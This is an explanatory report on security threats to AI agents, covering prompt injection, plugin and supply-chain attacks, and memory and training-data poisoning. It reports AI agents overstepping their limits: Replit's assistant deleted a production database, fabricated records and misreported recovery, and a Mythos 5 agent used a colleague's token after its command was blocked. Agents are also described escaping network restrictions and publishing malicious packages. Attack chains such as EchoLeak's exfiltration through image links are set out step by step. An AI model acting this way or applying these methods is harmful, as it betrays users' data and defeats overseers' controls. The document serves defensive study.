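Suppose the sales manager asks the assistant to answer the morning's customer enquiries. One of them comes from an attacker who wants a copy of another customer's contract.

1. The attacker's email contains a plausible question about prices. It also contains a passage that presents finding the contract and sending it to an outside address as a normal part of handling the enquiry.
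2. The model asks to read the new messages. The assistant has permission to read mail, so the harness runs the tool and appends the full text of the email to the context.
3. The model asks for a search of the shared drive. The manager never asked for this contract, but the assistant has permission to search the drive, so the harness runs the search and returns the file.
4. The model calls the send tool with the contract attached. The assistant writes to customers outside the company every day, so the harness sends the message.
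5. The model answers the question about prices and reports that it has dealt with the enquiries. The report is true as far as it goes.

The attack fails if the model ignores the passage, as current models often do. It also fails at the fourth step if the code behind the send tool requires a person to approve outside mail. Without such a rule, the hostile passage only has to change the model's tool calls, because the harness will execute them.

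Willison (2025), a programmer who has followed these attacks for years, calls the combination behind them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. The sales assistant has all three, as would almost any assistant that could do the same job.

### The confused deputy

This theft involves no stolen password or broken permission. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes the same pattern in a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

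The sales assistant is a deputy in Hardy's sense. It can search the company's drive when the attacker can't, and the harness checks only the assistant's permissions. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) makes the same point by comparison with Unix programs that run with their owner's privileges no matter who starts them.

Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. Hardy's compiler could have opened the debugging file with the user's rights instead of its own, since it was clear which file name came from the user. But a language model produces a tool call from its whole context, and nothing in the call records whether the manager's request or the stranger's email prompted it. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends that designers limit what a confused model can do.

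### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, built an attack of this kind against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. The flaw became public on 11 June, when it was listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and classifies the flaw as command injection. David C considers that family of vulnerabilities a misleading model for prompt injection.

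Only the organisation's employees could use Copilot, but an outside attacker just had to email one of them. Copilot could not send email, so Aim Labs had to find another way to get the data out. Ravia describes a chain of failures.

- **Retrieval.** Copilot looks up material related to each question, so the email had to seem relevant. Aim Labs made it long and gave it sections on many common office topics, which led Copilot to retrieve it for a range of questions.
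- **Detection.** Microsoft had a classifier to catch injections. The email read as if it were addressed to a human and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.
- **The theft.** The email directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and place it inside the web address of an image in its answer. It also directed the model not to mention the email.
- **The answer filter.** Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed some less common ways of writing them.
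- **The browser.** A browser loads images without waiting for a click. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request, and it delivered the data to the attacker's server.

The last two failures are conventional software flaws, and Microsoft could fix them with ordinary code. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that later changes strip embedded images and the overlooked kinds of link from incoming outside content. The classifier's failure is harder to fix because an email asking its reader to compile information is normal office correspondence, and Ravia concedes that recognising this one as an attack is inherently difficult.

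Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability of its kind in a major AI product. "Zero-click" means that the employee never had to open the email or follow a link, but did have to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into the context. Willison considers it less novel, calling it an extended variant of attacks that had already appeared in a dozen products.

Aim Labs has also given two different accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the lab's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a shorter Q&A page, says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. Either way, the default configuration was vulnerable.

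EchoLeak, a demonstration against a real product, showed that an outsider could get past several layers of a large company's defences with one email. Microsoft confirmed that it had affected no customers and, as Reddy and Gujral report, said there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

### Hostile text in the wild

Researchers continue to demonstrate these attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. There is less evidence about real attackers, and much of it shows only that someone wrote hostile text, not that any agent obeyed it.

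Google searched Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, for injections aimed at visiting agents. Most apparent hits were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that the genuine injections included pranks, attempts to keep agents away, search-engine manipulation and some malicious attacks. The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Google, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. A few pages contained instructions for an assistant to delete all the files on its user's machine, though Google thought these crude attempts were unlikely to succeed. The search used known injection patterns, so it could easily have missed a text like the EchoLeak email, which looked like ordinary correspondence.

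Some of the live pages are plainly criminal. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page selling "military glasses" with fake discounts and fake comments. The page also contained hidden text meant to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed reviewer. It also lists pages designed to trigger payments or to leak or destroy data. Unit 42 rates some of these attacks as critical, but it bases the ratings on what the attacker intended because defenders can rarely see which attacks succeed.

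The security company Zscaler documented two real attack campaigns. One used a site posing as software documentation, with a payment link in the machine-readable part of the page and instructions hidden from human visitors. The other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* adds that the attackers first raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them.

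Criminals have also begun to sell injection tools. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described advertisements on closed forums for software that hides injections in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint, an email security company, considers the techniques real but experimental, and doubts whether an agent would process the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) notes that Proofpoint had not established that criminals were widely exploiting the techniques. Proofpoint guesses that criminals have little need to change their methods because deceiving people still works so well.

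Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a file of instructions for coding agents on a customer's computer. The file was disguised as engineering guidelines and was meant to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious software package, but Forever's software stopped the installation. Nobody knows how the file got there, though a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. When the researchers tested the attack themselves, mostly with a harmless stand-in for the malware, Codex ran the package in more than 90% of attempts. These tests don't show how many people the file has harmed.

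### The Alibaba Cloud prompts

The most recent case involves a legitimate company. At the start of December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had responded to ordinary queries with instructions for his AI agent instead of answers. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text was 7,153 bytes long and contained requests for information that the queries didn't require: the computer's login name and public IP address, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's task, standing instructions and available tools.

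The developer's checks suggest that the text came from Alibaba Cloud itself. The connection had a valid certificate for the company's domain. *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the text also appeared when he used a different program that identified itself as the official tool, and disappeared when he changed the version number it gave. These are one person's tests, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

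Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the prompt. It said that frequent calls from an agent had triggered a defence against automated abuse, and that it wanted the information only to recognise attacks. It promised to stop using prompts as a countermeasure. Its explanation doesn't fully fit the developer's tests, in which a single request was enough to trigger the prompt, although his earlier hour of heavy use may have left his account flagged.

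The developer's agent sent nothing back, and the company has not said whether it received data from anyone else. The injection was sent to a real customer, but it caused no known loss. The case also shows the limits of trusting a source. The certificate proved where the response came from, but customers who rely on a cloud provider for billing data have not agreed to let the provider question their agents.

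### What the attacker gains by acting at runtime

An attacker who poisons pretraining data has to get text past a crawler and a set of filters, then wait for a model to be trained on it. The EchoLeak attacker did not need direct access to Copilot or its weights. A calendar invitation can be even easier to deliver than an email that has to seem relevant. Proofpoint describes one that appeared in the victim's calendar without the victim accepting it. An assistant with inbox access can also act on a message the instant it arrives, as Daniel Rapp of Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum, so its user may have no chance to read the message first.

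The attacker can also try again, changing the wording, topic or pretext with almost no effort. Resending the same email may achieve little, because the model may reject it for the same reason each time. Attackers often lack feedback, since a failed injection may produce only a polite reply about prices, but they can buy the same product and practise on it. Experimenting on the victim's own agent is riskier. David C advises companies to watch for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

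Finally, a runtime attacker can choose one victim. Poisoned training data can target a group, as the backdoor triggered by a company's name in a file path did, but the attacker has to choose the target before the model exists. Someone sending an email can pick a firm in the morning, mention a project it announced the day before, and write to the employee who handles that project. Ravia describes studying a target to predict which questions its staff will ask their assistant.

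The damage depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that can only summarise a message may give its user a false summary. For an agent with tools, David C advises assuming the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to all of them. At the sales company, this would mean a stranger could search the shared drive and send mail in the company's name.

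## How do tools and plugins become routes of attack?

When a malicious email causes the sales assistant to send a contract to a stranger, the send tool works as designed and delivers the message to the address the model supplied. This is tool misuse, in which an agent calls a working tool for a harmful purpose. The contract could also leak through a bug in the harness or a tool, or through a plugin that its supplier has made malicious.

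The cause determines who can fix the problem. The company can withdraw the assistant's permission to send mail, but only the harness's programmers can fix a bug in the harness. Removing a hostile plugin may come too late, because its code may already have copied every password on the machine.

### Tool misuse without an attacker

Tool misuse is caused either by prompt injection or by overreach, in which the agent takes a harmful step that its user never authorised while carrying out an honest request. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database, the live copy that a business depends on, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It also made up thousands of records and wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) takes the case from a report by OWASP,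 an organisation that catalogues software weaknesses.

A series of reasonable steps can end just as badly. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own computer, for a basic security check. Through tool calls that were each easy to justify on their own, the agent changed the firewall without authorisation and restarted services until nobody could reach the system.

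Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model released with two sets of safeguards, reports a direct test of overreach. Anthropic collected internal transcripts of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a Claude model had done something destructive without adequate permission, such as deleting files or changing a production database. The researchers cut off each transcript just before the destructive action and had several models continue for up to eight actions. Another Claude model, Opus 4.7, simulated the results of most tool calls so that the test couldn't damage real systems, and scored what each model did.

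Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as the earlier Mythos Preview, and more likely than Claude Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to affect more, for example a shared database where another model might have damaged only local code. It bypassed safety checks and went beyond the request more often than Opus 4.8 did. Yet it had the best result so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection, so a model can evidently improve at resisting attackers without respecting its user's limits any better.

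The test began from sessions that had already gone wrong, so its scores don't measure how often the model overreaches in ordinary work. Anthropic says such behaviour is rare in absolute terms and says it flags 1–2% of sessions. If the same rate applied, a company whose developers run 1,000 sessions a week would have 10 to 20 flagged sessions to investigate.

An obstacle can lead an agent to overreach. In a transcript from a separate automated audit, the auditors asked Mythos 5 to submit a code change through GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. The usual command was blocked "due to security concerns". The model searched the environment, found another employee's access token, noted in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway. The block covered one way of reaching GitHub, but the token left another open. No hostile text had suggested using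 the token. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during reckless actions and concluded that the model is aware that they are transgressive, so reminding it of the rule may achieve little.

Overreach can also harm outsiders. SC Media (2026) summarises two cases from an OWASP review of the third quarter of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their network restrictions and ran code on 41 production machines at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other case, a Mythos 5 agent under evaluation found setup instructions naming a software package that didn't exist. The agent published a malicious package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One was a security scanner, and the agent used credentials from it to enter a security company's infrastructure.

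### Bugs that turn text into commands

A harness can have bugs, like any other software. Some of these bugs let text trigger an action that the permission rules should have blocked.

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In one mode, the agent can run commands on a user-approved list without asking first. A user might put `git branch` on the list because it normally only shows the parallel versions of a project.

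Before version 2.3, the list had a gap. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, Cursor ran certain shell built-ins without checking the list or asking the user. Shell built-ins are commands that belong to the command-line program itself. Some of them can change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start. The attack therefore had two parts:

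1. Hostile text, perhaps on a web page, got the agent to change a setting. Cursor didn't ask the user about this.
2. The agent ran an approved command such as `git branch`. The command's name was the same as ever, but the altered setting made it run the attacker's code.

The list helped the attacker with the second part by automatically approving the command that the attack needed. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026), the Pillar Security report that disclosed the flaw, adds that the attack worked even when the list was empty. The attack also subverted commands that users approved themselves, since a user who sees a request to run `git branch` has no reason to refuse it.

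Pillar reported the flaw in August 2025 and Cursor fixed it in January 2026. The catalogue entry records no exploitation, but that assessment dates from 14 January, the day Pillar published its report. Tampering with environment variables is an old technique, already described in research from 2020. *The Agent Security Paradox* explains that the attacker used to need direct access to the machine. An agent that reads outside content and runs commands removes that requirement.

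Other products have had comparable flaws. Help Net Security lists a 2025 flaw in OpenAI's Codex that let the agent's own output redefine the boundary of its sandbox. Another, rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity, let attackers run code remotely through MCP software used by hundreds of thousands of developers.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, searched for such bugs systematically. They applied STRIDE, an established scheme for classifying security threats, to the points where OpenClaw takes in and acts on data it doesn't control. This gave them five categories of weakness.

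| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Outside text enters the prompt or the memory as though it were a trusted instruction |
| Tool and skill execution | Text from the model or a user changes which file the harness opens or which command it runs |
| Permission and isolation | The harness fails to keep a tool or skill inside its allotted space |
| Network and communication | The harness fetches an address that an attacker chose, or writes passwords into a log |
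| Authentication and authorisation | The harness acts on a request without properly checking who sent it |

Several of these weaknesses can undo a protection that works well by itself. For example, a harmless skill doesn't ensure safety if the harness runs its setup code before checking permissions, and a sandbox doesn't help if the harness looks for the tool's files outside the sandbox.

The team then wrote rules for two programs that scan source code without running it, 47 for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL. They based the rules on 229 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code and tested them on 217 later ones. Semgrep found 21.7% of the later flaws with its standard rules and 66.8% with the new ones. CodeQL's detection rate rose from 13.8% to 75.1%.

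All of these flaws were already known and came from one project. When Zhang and colleagues tried the rules on live code, people had to sort through many false alarms by hand. The standard rules' low scores matter more for a deployer, because a company that runs an ordinary code scanner over its agent's harness may miss most such bugs.

Advisory counts are a poor way to compare products. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's survey found 57 advisories for the workflow platform n8n, 22 for Claude Code and 15 for AutoGPT. A project may have many advisories because its code is bad, because many people examine it, or because it publishes every flaw it finds.

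### What a hostile plugin can do

A hostile plugin can attack in two ways. Its code runs with whatever access the computer gives it and can read files or contact a server without any help from the model. The plugin also supplies text, which the harness puts into the model's context. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes a compromised tool as both a code-execution threat and an injection route.

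A tool adds text to the model's context through its results and its description. Results enter after a call, while descriptions enter before any call because the model needs them to decide which tool to use. Suppose the sales company installs a currency converter whose description contains instructions for handling contracts. The model may read those instructions every time it answers a customer, even if the converter is never used.

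Skills depend even more on text. A skill is a package of written procedures, often with scripts attached, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The agent is supposed to follow these procedures, so an attacker who writes a skill doesn't have to disguise instructions as data. Deng and colleagues showed how a malicious skill could replace a legitimate OpenClaw function. When the user made a normal request, the agent returned output that the attacker had chosen.

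Malicious skills have already appeared in public marketplaces. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found more than 300 on repositories such as ClawHub, which offers skills for OpenClaw, and hundreds more that leak credentials through the model's context. These counts don't show how many people installed the skills or lost anything. Deng and colleagues cite an audit in which about 26% of community-contributed tools had security vulnerabilities. Most of those could be honest programmers' mistakes, but even a mistake may expose a password that an attacker can use.

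### Fifteen clean versions and one added line

A user who approves a plugin approves its current code. The supplier can change that code later, and many systems install updates without asking the user again. If the plugin runs on the supplier's server, the code may change without an update that the user could notice.

The best-known example is postmark-mcp, a package for sending email through the Postmark service. Its developer copied the code of Postmark's official MCP server and published it under the same name on npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the theft, the first fifteen versions were clean. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

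The model's tool call contained a recipient, a subject and a message. The plugin added the extra recipient in its own code after receiving the call, then truthfully reported that it had sent the email, so the model had no way to detect the change. Neither a harness that checked each call nor a person who approved outgoing mail would have caught it, because the call listed only the intended recipient. The extra address did appear in the mail server's logs.

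The developer published all fifteen clean versions of the package within about two days. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. A tool can be legitimate for months before it turns hostile, as Koi warns, but that didn't happen here.

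The scale of the theft is also uncertain. Koi estimates that about 300 organisations were sending the thief 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth were in active use. The Hacker News, however, reports 1,643 downloads in total. Nobody has published a count of victims. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove the copies already on people's machines.

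### LiteLLM, March 2026

An attacker can also take over an honest supplier's package. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. Several agent frameworks, including CrewAI, DSPy and Microsoft GraphRAG, depend on it, so a company can run LiteLLM without having chosen it.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two hostile versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran when preparing releases. They identify three weaknesses. The build system didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, so it ran a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment. That environment also held the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers used the stolen passwords to upload the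 hostile versions directly, so they didn't need to alter LiteLLM's public source code.

The hostile versions of LiteLLM searched a machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that let programs log in to other computers. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's own.

Accounts of the scale disagree:

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
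|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | About 47,000 |
| OWASP, via Help Net Security | Three hours | Nearly 47,000 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) deserves the most weight, because PyPI runs the registry and took the versions down. The lower download figure matches a count in *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) by FutureSearch, whose engineer helped expose the attack. That count covers only the first 46 minutes, after which FutureSearch believed PyPI had quarantined the versions. OWASP pairs a roughly correct duration with a download count that covers less than a third of that time. The 40-minute figure comes from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written during the first week of the investigation.

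OWASP also blames the attack on a bot called hackerbot-claw, which it says needed no human direction after launch. PyPI and LiteLLM attribute the attack to stolen credentials and don't mention a bot, so OWASP's claim about the bot needs better evidence.

There were probably fewer victims than downloads, since automated systems may fetch a package many times a day. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest, rather than one the user had chosen. FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM (88%) would have accepted the hostile versions. In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

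### LiteLLM, October 2026

After March, LiteLLM separated its build steps, moved towards short-lived publishing credentials and began signing releases so that users could check where they came from. On 21 October 2026, its own pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reconstructs the attack for the company.

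1. On 27 May, a configuration file in one of the company's public repositories exposed the master key to an internal platform for running agents. Staff soon removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of the company's account. The platform needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one gave control over every repository.
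3. The attacker used it to steal more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code, started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. LiteLLM had normally required approval from an account tied to a device in its office, but had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster.

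The signature on this release correctly showed that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the file, but it couldn't show that the code was safe, because the attacker controlled what went into the pipeline. The second step reversed the usual direction of a plugin attack. An agent platform had far more access than it needed, and the attacker used that access to get into a supplier and, through the supplier, into other people's agents.

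Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and that ready-made installations containing it remained available for about 50 minutes longer. The malware searched for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, as well as the usual passwords. About four and a half hours after the data left victims' machines, researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials and checking which AI models they could reach.

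Malware has also started to use coding agents to keep itself running. In May and June 2026, two waves of self-spreading malware compromised packages across several public registries. The first hit more than 170 packages, and the second put backdoors into 32 Red Hat packages. According to SC Media, the malware exploited configuration files for coding assistants such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor in a way that could cause it to run again later.

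### Why training cannot settle these cases

Better training would prevent some of this harm if it taught models to ignore instructions in tool descriptions and to accept a blocked command as final rather than look for a colleague's token. Both improvements help only when the model has a decision to make.

Training also happens too early to teach a model which particular plugins are hostile. On 17 September 2025, no model could have learned from its training data that version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp was hostile, because that version hadn't existed the day before. A developer can teach a model to be suspicious of unfamiliar plugins, but this package had the same name and nearly the same code as an official one, so a model that recognised the name might well have trusted it more.

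A model with perfect judgement would still depend on what the harness showed it.

| Attack | What the model sees | Could a better model prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tool description | The attacker's text | Yes, by not following it |
| The Cursor flaw, through injection | The attacker's text | Yes, though the bug would remain for the next attempt |
| The added line in postmark-mcp | An ordinary email and a report of success | No |
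| The LiteLLM malware | Usually nothing | Only if the model itself chose to install the package |

The last row has an exception because coding agents sometimes choose which packages to install, and a cautious model could then pick an older version. More often, software installs its own dependencies. The March malware ran at installation. The October malware ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. A hostile version of the AI company Mistral's Python library, published in May, ran when a program loaded it. LiteLLM's software contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads the library (LiteLLM, 2026), so this design protected it regardless of any model's behaviour.

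The March attack reached FutureSearch (2026) in this way. The attackers uploaded the second malicious version of LiteLLM at 10:52 UTC. At 10:58, Cursor started a plugin server on an engineer's laptop, and the server's installer fetched the newest LiteLLM because the plugin depended on it. The engineer discovered the attack only by investigating why the laptop had frozen. The malicious code arrived while the editor was loading its tools, before any model could make or refuse a tool call.

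## Which attacks cross from one stage to the other?

Some attacks need both training and runtime, or start in one stage and take effect through the other, unlike a hostile email, which works entirely at runtime. Attacks that cross stages are hard to defend against because the developer and the deployer may each see only part of the attack.

### Who supplies the trigger?

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger turns up in the model's context, so something has to put the trigger there at runtime.

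If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker has to deliver it, for example in an email or on a web page, much as in an indirect prompt injection. But the text can be harder to recognise than an injection because it doesn't have to contain instructions, since the agent already learned what to do during training.

The trigger can instead be an ordinary string that the victim supplies, like the company name in a file path that Hu and colleagues used in their pretraining experiment. A filter on incoming mail and web pages would then have nothing to catch. But the attacker has less control, because when the backdoor fires depends on the victim's working habits.

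Natural-looking triggers can also be easier to teach. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the demonstrations used to train a web-browsing agent. The agent leaked data in 98.2% of tasks when the trigger resembled the hidden labels that describe a page to screen readers, but in only 8.4% when it was a string of random identifiers. Raising the poisoned share to 25% increased the random trigger's leak rate to 59.0% but made the agent noticeably worse at its ordinary tasks.

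Clean training can even complete the attack. Hu and colleagues' backdoor hardly showed in the pretrained models, which had not yet learned the chat format agents use. After clean fine-tuning taught them the format, the models produced the malicious command. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have judged it safe.

### One false entry, from email to invoice

Memory poisoning changes what an agent does later without touching its weights. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give the example of an email that misstates a user's preference about invoices. In the sales assistant, the attack could go like this:

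1. On Monday the assistant reads an email which mentions, among ordinary business, that the manager likes copies of invoices to go to a certain outside address. The manager has no such preference.
2. The assistant answers the email. It has no invoice to send, so nothing goes wrong that day.
3. When the session ends, the harness condenses it into notes for later use. One note records the false preference and omits that a stranger's email was the source.
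4. On Thursday the manager asks the assistant to invoice a customer. The email is no longer in the context, but the harness searches the memory, finds the note and places it beside the manager's request.
5. The assistant sends the invoice, with a copy to the attacker.
6. The harness saves notes on Thursday's session too. The memory now contains a precedent for sending the copy, which makes the preference look established.

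The false preference stored in the agent's memory persists as a training-time change would, although the attacker needed only an email account to plant it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes such stored content as a dormant implant once an agent reloads it in later sessions. Unlike an implant in the weights, the false preference disappears if the deployer clears the memory.

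*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways step 3 can happen. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something. It may follow a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful. The harness may summarise a long conversation to free up space and keep the attacker's claim in the summary. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a written procedure, and if an attacker has slipped an extra step into the task, the procedure will include it. Each later run that finishes without an error makes the procedure look more reliable.

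### How often does a stored entry cause harm?

Yang and colleagues followed single memory entries through long sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each task was a separate session with a fresh context, but all the sessions shared one memory. They added hostile text to one tool result in the first session, then let the ordinary tasks continue. They repeated this with five memory systems.

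The table covers sequences that stayed within one type of work and were run with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. "Stored" is the share of runs in which at least part of the hostile text entered the memory, and "retrieved" is the share of later tasks for which the memory returned it. The last two columns give the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attack in at least one later session. For the tuned text, another model rewrote the attack for each memory system, using feedback from practice runs.

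| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Later attack, original text | Later attack, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

*The "stored" and "retrieved" columns are for the original text.*

Attacks rarely failed because the hostile text wasn't stored. Graphiti kept almost all of it, but its search returns short extracted facts, and in one banking run these left the hostile text out. Even when the search returned the entry, the agent acted on it in only about a quarter of tasks with the original text and 14% with Mem0.

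A test that stops at the end of the first session can badly underestimate this risk. With Graphiti, the tuned text made the agent misbehave immediately in 4.3% of runs and later in 30.1%. With Mem0, the figures were 9.7% and 39.8%. Part of the difference arises because the entry could affect several later tasks in each run.

Harmless conversations already in memory offer some protection. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 of them first, the planted entry affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. The task sequences were long, however, and 45.2% of runs with Memora still included at least one attack. The study also planted only one entry per run, whereas an attacker can send several by email.

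The harness can matter as much as the model. Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, on the same model. They planted false facts that contained no instruction, such as an invented company policy. On OpenClaw, 8.3% of these reached memory, and 5.9% of the stored ones changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. On Hermes, the rates were 64.5% and 42.1%. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for Hermes. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory into the standing instructions of every session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

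Filters built for prompt injection often miss such entries. Dash and colleagues tried four, and the best caught 84.4% of attacks with overt signs, such as commands to remember something, but only 42.5% of the false facts and invented precedents. Three of the filters also had versions retrained or adapted for memory attacks, and none of these caught more than 47% of the false facts and invented precedents. A filter that is given only the text cannot tell a false statement about company policy from a true one.

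### User feedback as training data

Many developers also train new models on some of the records from earlier models' work as agents, and the new models produce more records once deployed. A runtime attacker who gets text into the records used for training has reached the training data without breaking into any system.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this live data poisoning in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. They imagine an AI travel agent that learns from ratings, and an attacker who uses automated accounts to give it five stars whenever it picks a fraudulent provider.

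*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this attack with an ordinary user who can only type prompts and vote on the answers. The user can phrase a prompt so that the model sometimes states a chosen falsehood, then upvote the answers that do. Each vote enters the training data with the logged prompt and answer. Training on these records makes the model more likely to repeat the falsehood, and the effect can carry over to prompts that only ask about the subject.

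The researchers simulated such records and mixed them with ordinary feedback. With 200 poisoned examples in a training set of 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. It also wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Adding clean feedback did little to weaken the attack. In a test with fake financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34%.

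The results for facts were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the usual amounts of poisoned data, it gave the answers it had learned in pretraining, and even 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000 produced the falsehood in only 16% of answers. Switching to another common training method cut the multiple-choice figure to about 11%. The coding result is more worrying for agents, because the model could already write the flawed code and the votes only had to make it do so regularly. Hillel and colleagues did not attack a commercial service, and providers may screen feedback in ways that outsiders can't see.

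### Task records from a hostile environment

Developers often train a small agent on records of a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher explores websites or uses tools, and the developer keeps the records of its successful tasks. Boisvert and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker controls part of what the teacher reads.

1. A web page or tool result contains a prompt injection.
2. The teacher obeys it, for instance by sending user data to an outside server, and carries on with its task.
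3. The record of the task passes the developer's quality checks.
4. The developer trains the smaller agent, the student, on that record among thousands of clean ones.
5. After release, the student meets the same hostile text and does what the teacher did.

The pipeline for the web-browsing experiment had two checks. One model described the goal of each recorded session, and another judged whether the actions made sense for that goal. Even so, 1,242 poisoned records entered a set of about 54,000. A second experiment, with an agent that used customer-service tools, had 200 poisoned records among 4,000.

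When the trained students were given the injection again, they followed it in 91.65% of web tasks and 100% of tool tasks, up from 41% and 17% before any of this training. The attacker still has to deliver the injection at runtime, but after training it nearly always works.

Some of that rise may come from the student becoming more competent. Before training, the web student completed only 0.6% of its ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed simply because it was bad at using a browser. A student trained on clean records would have been a better comparison.

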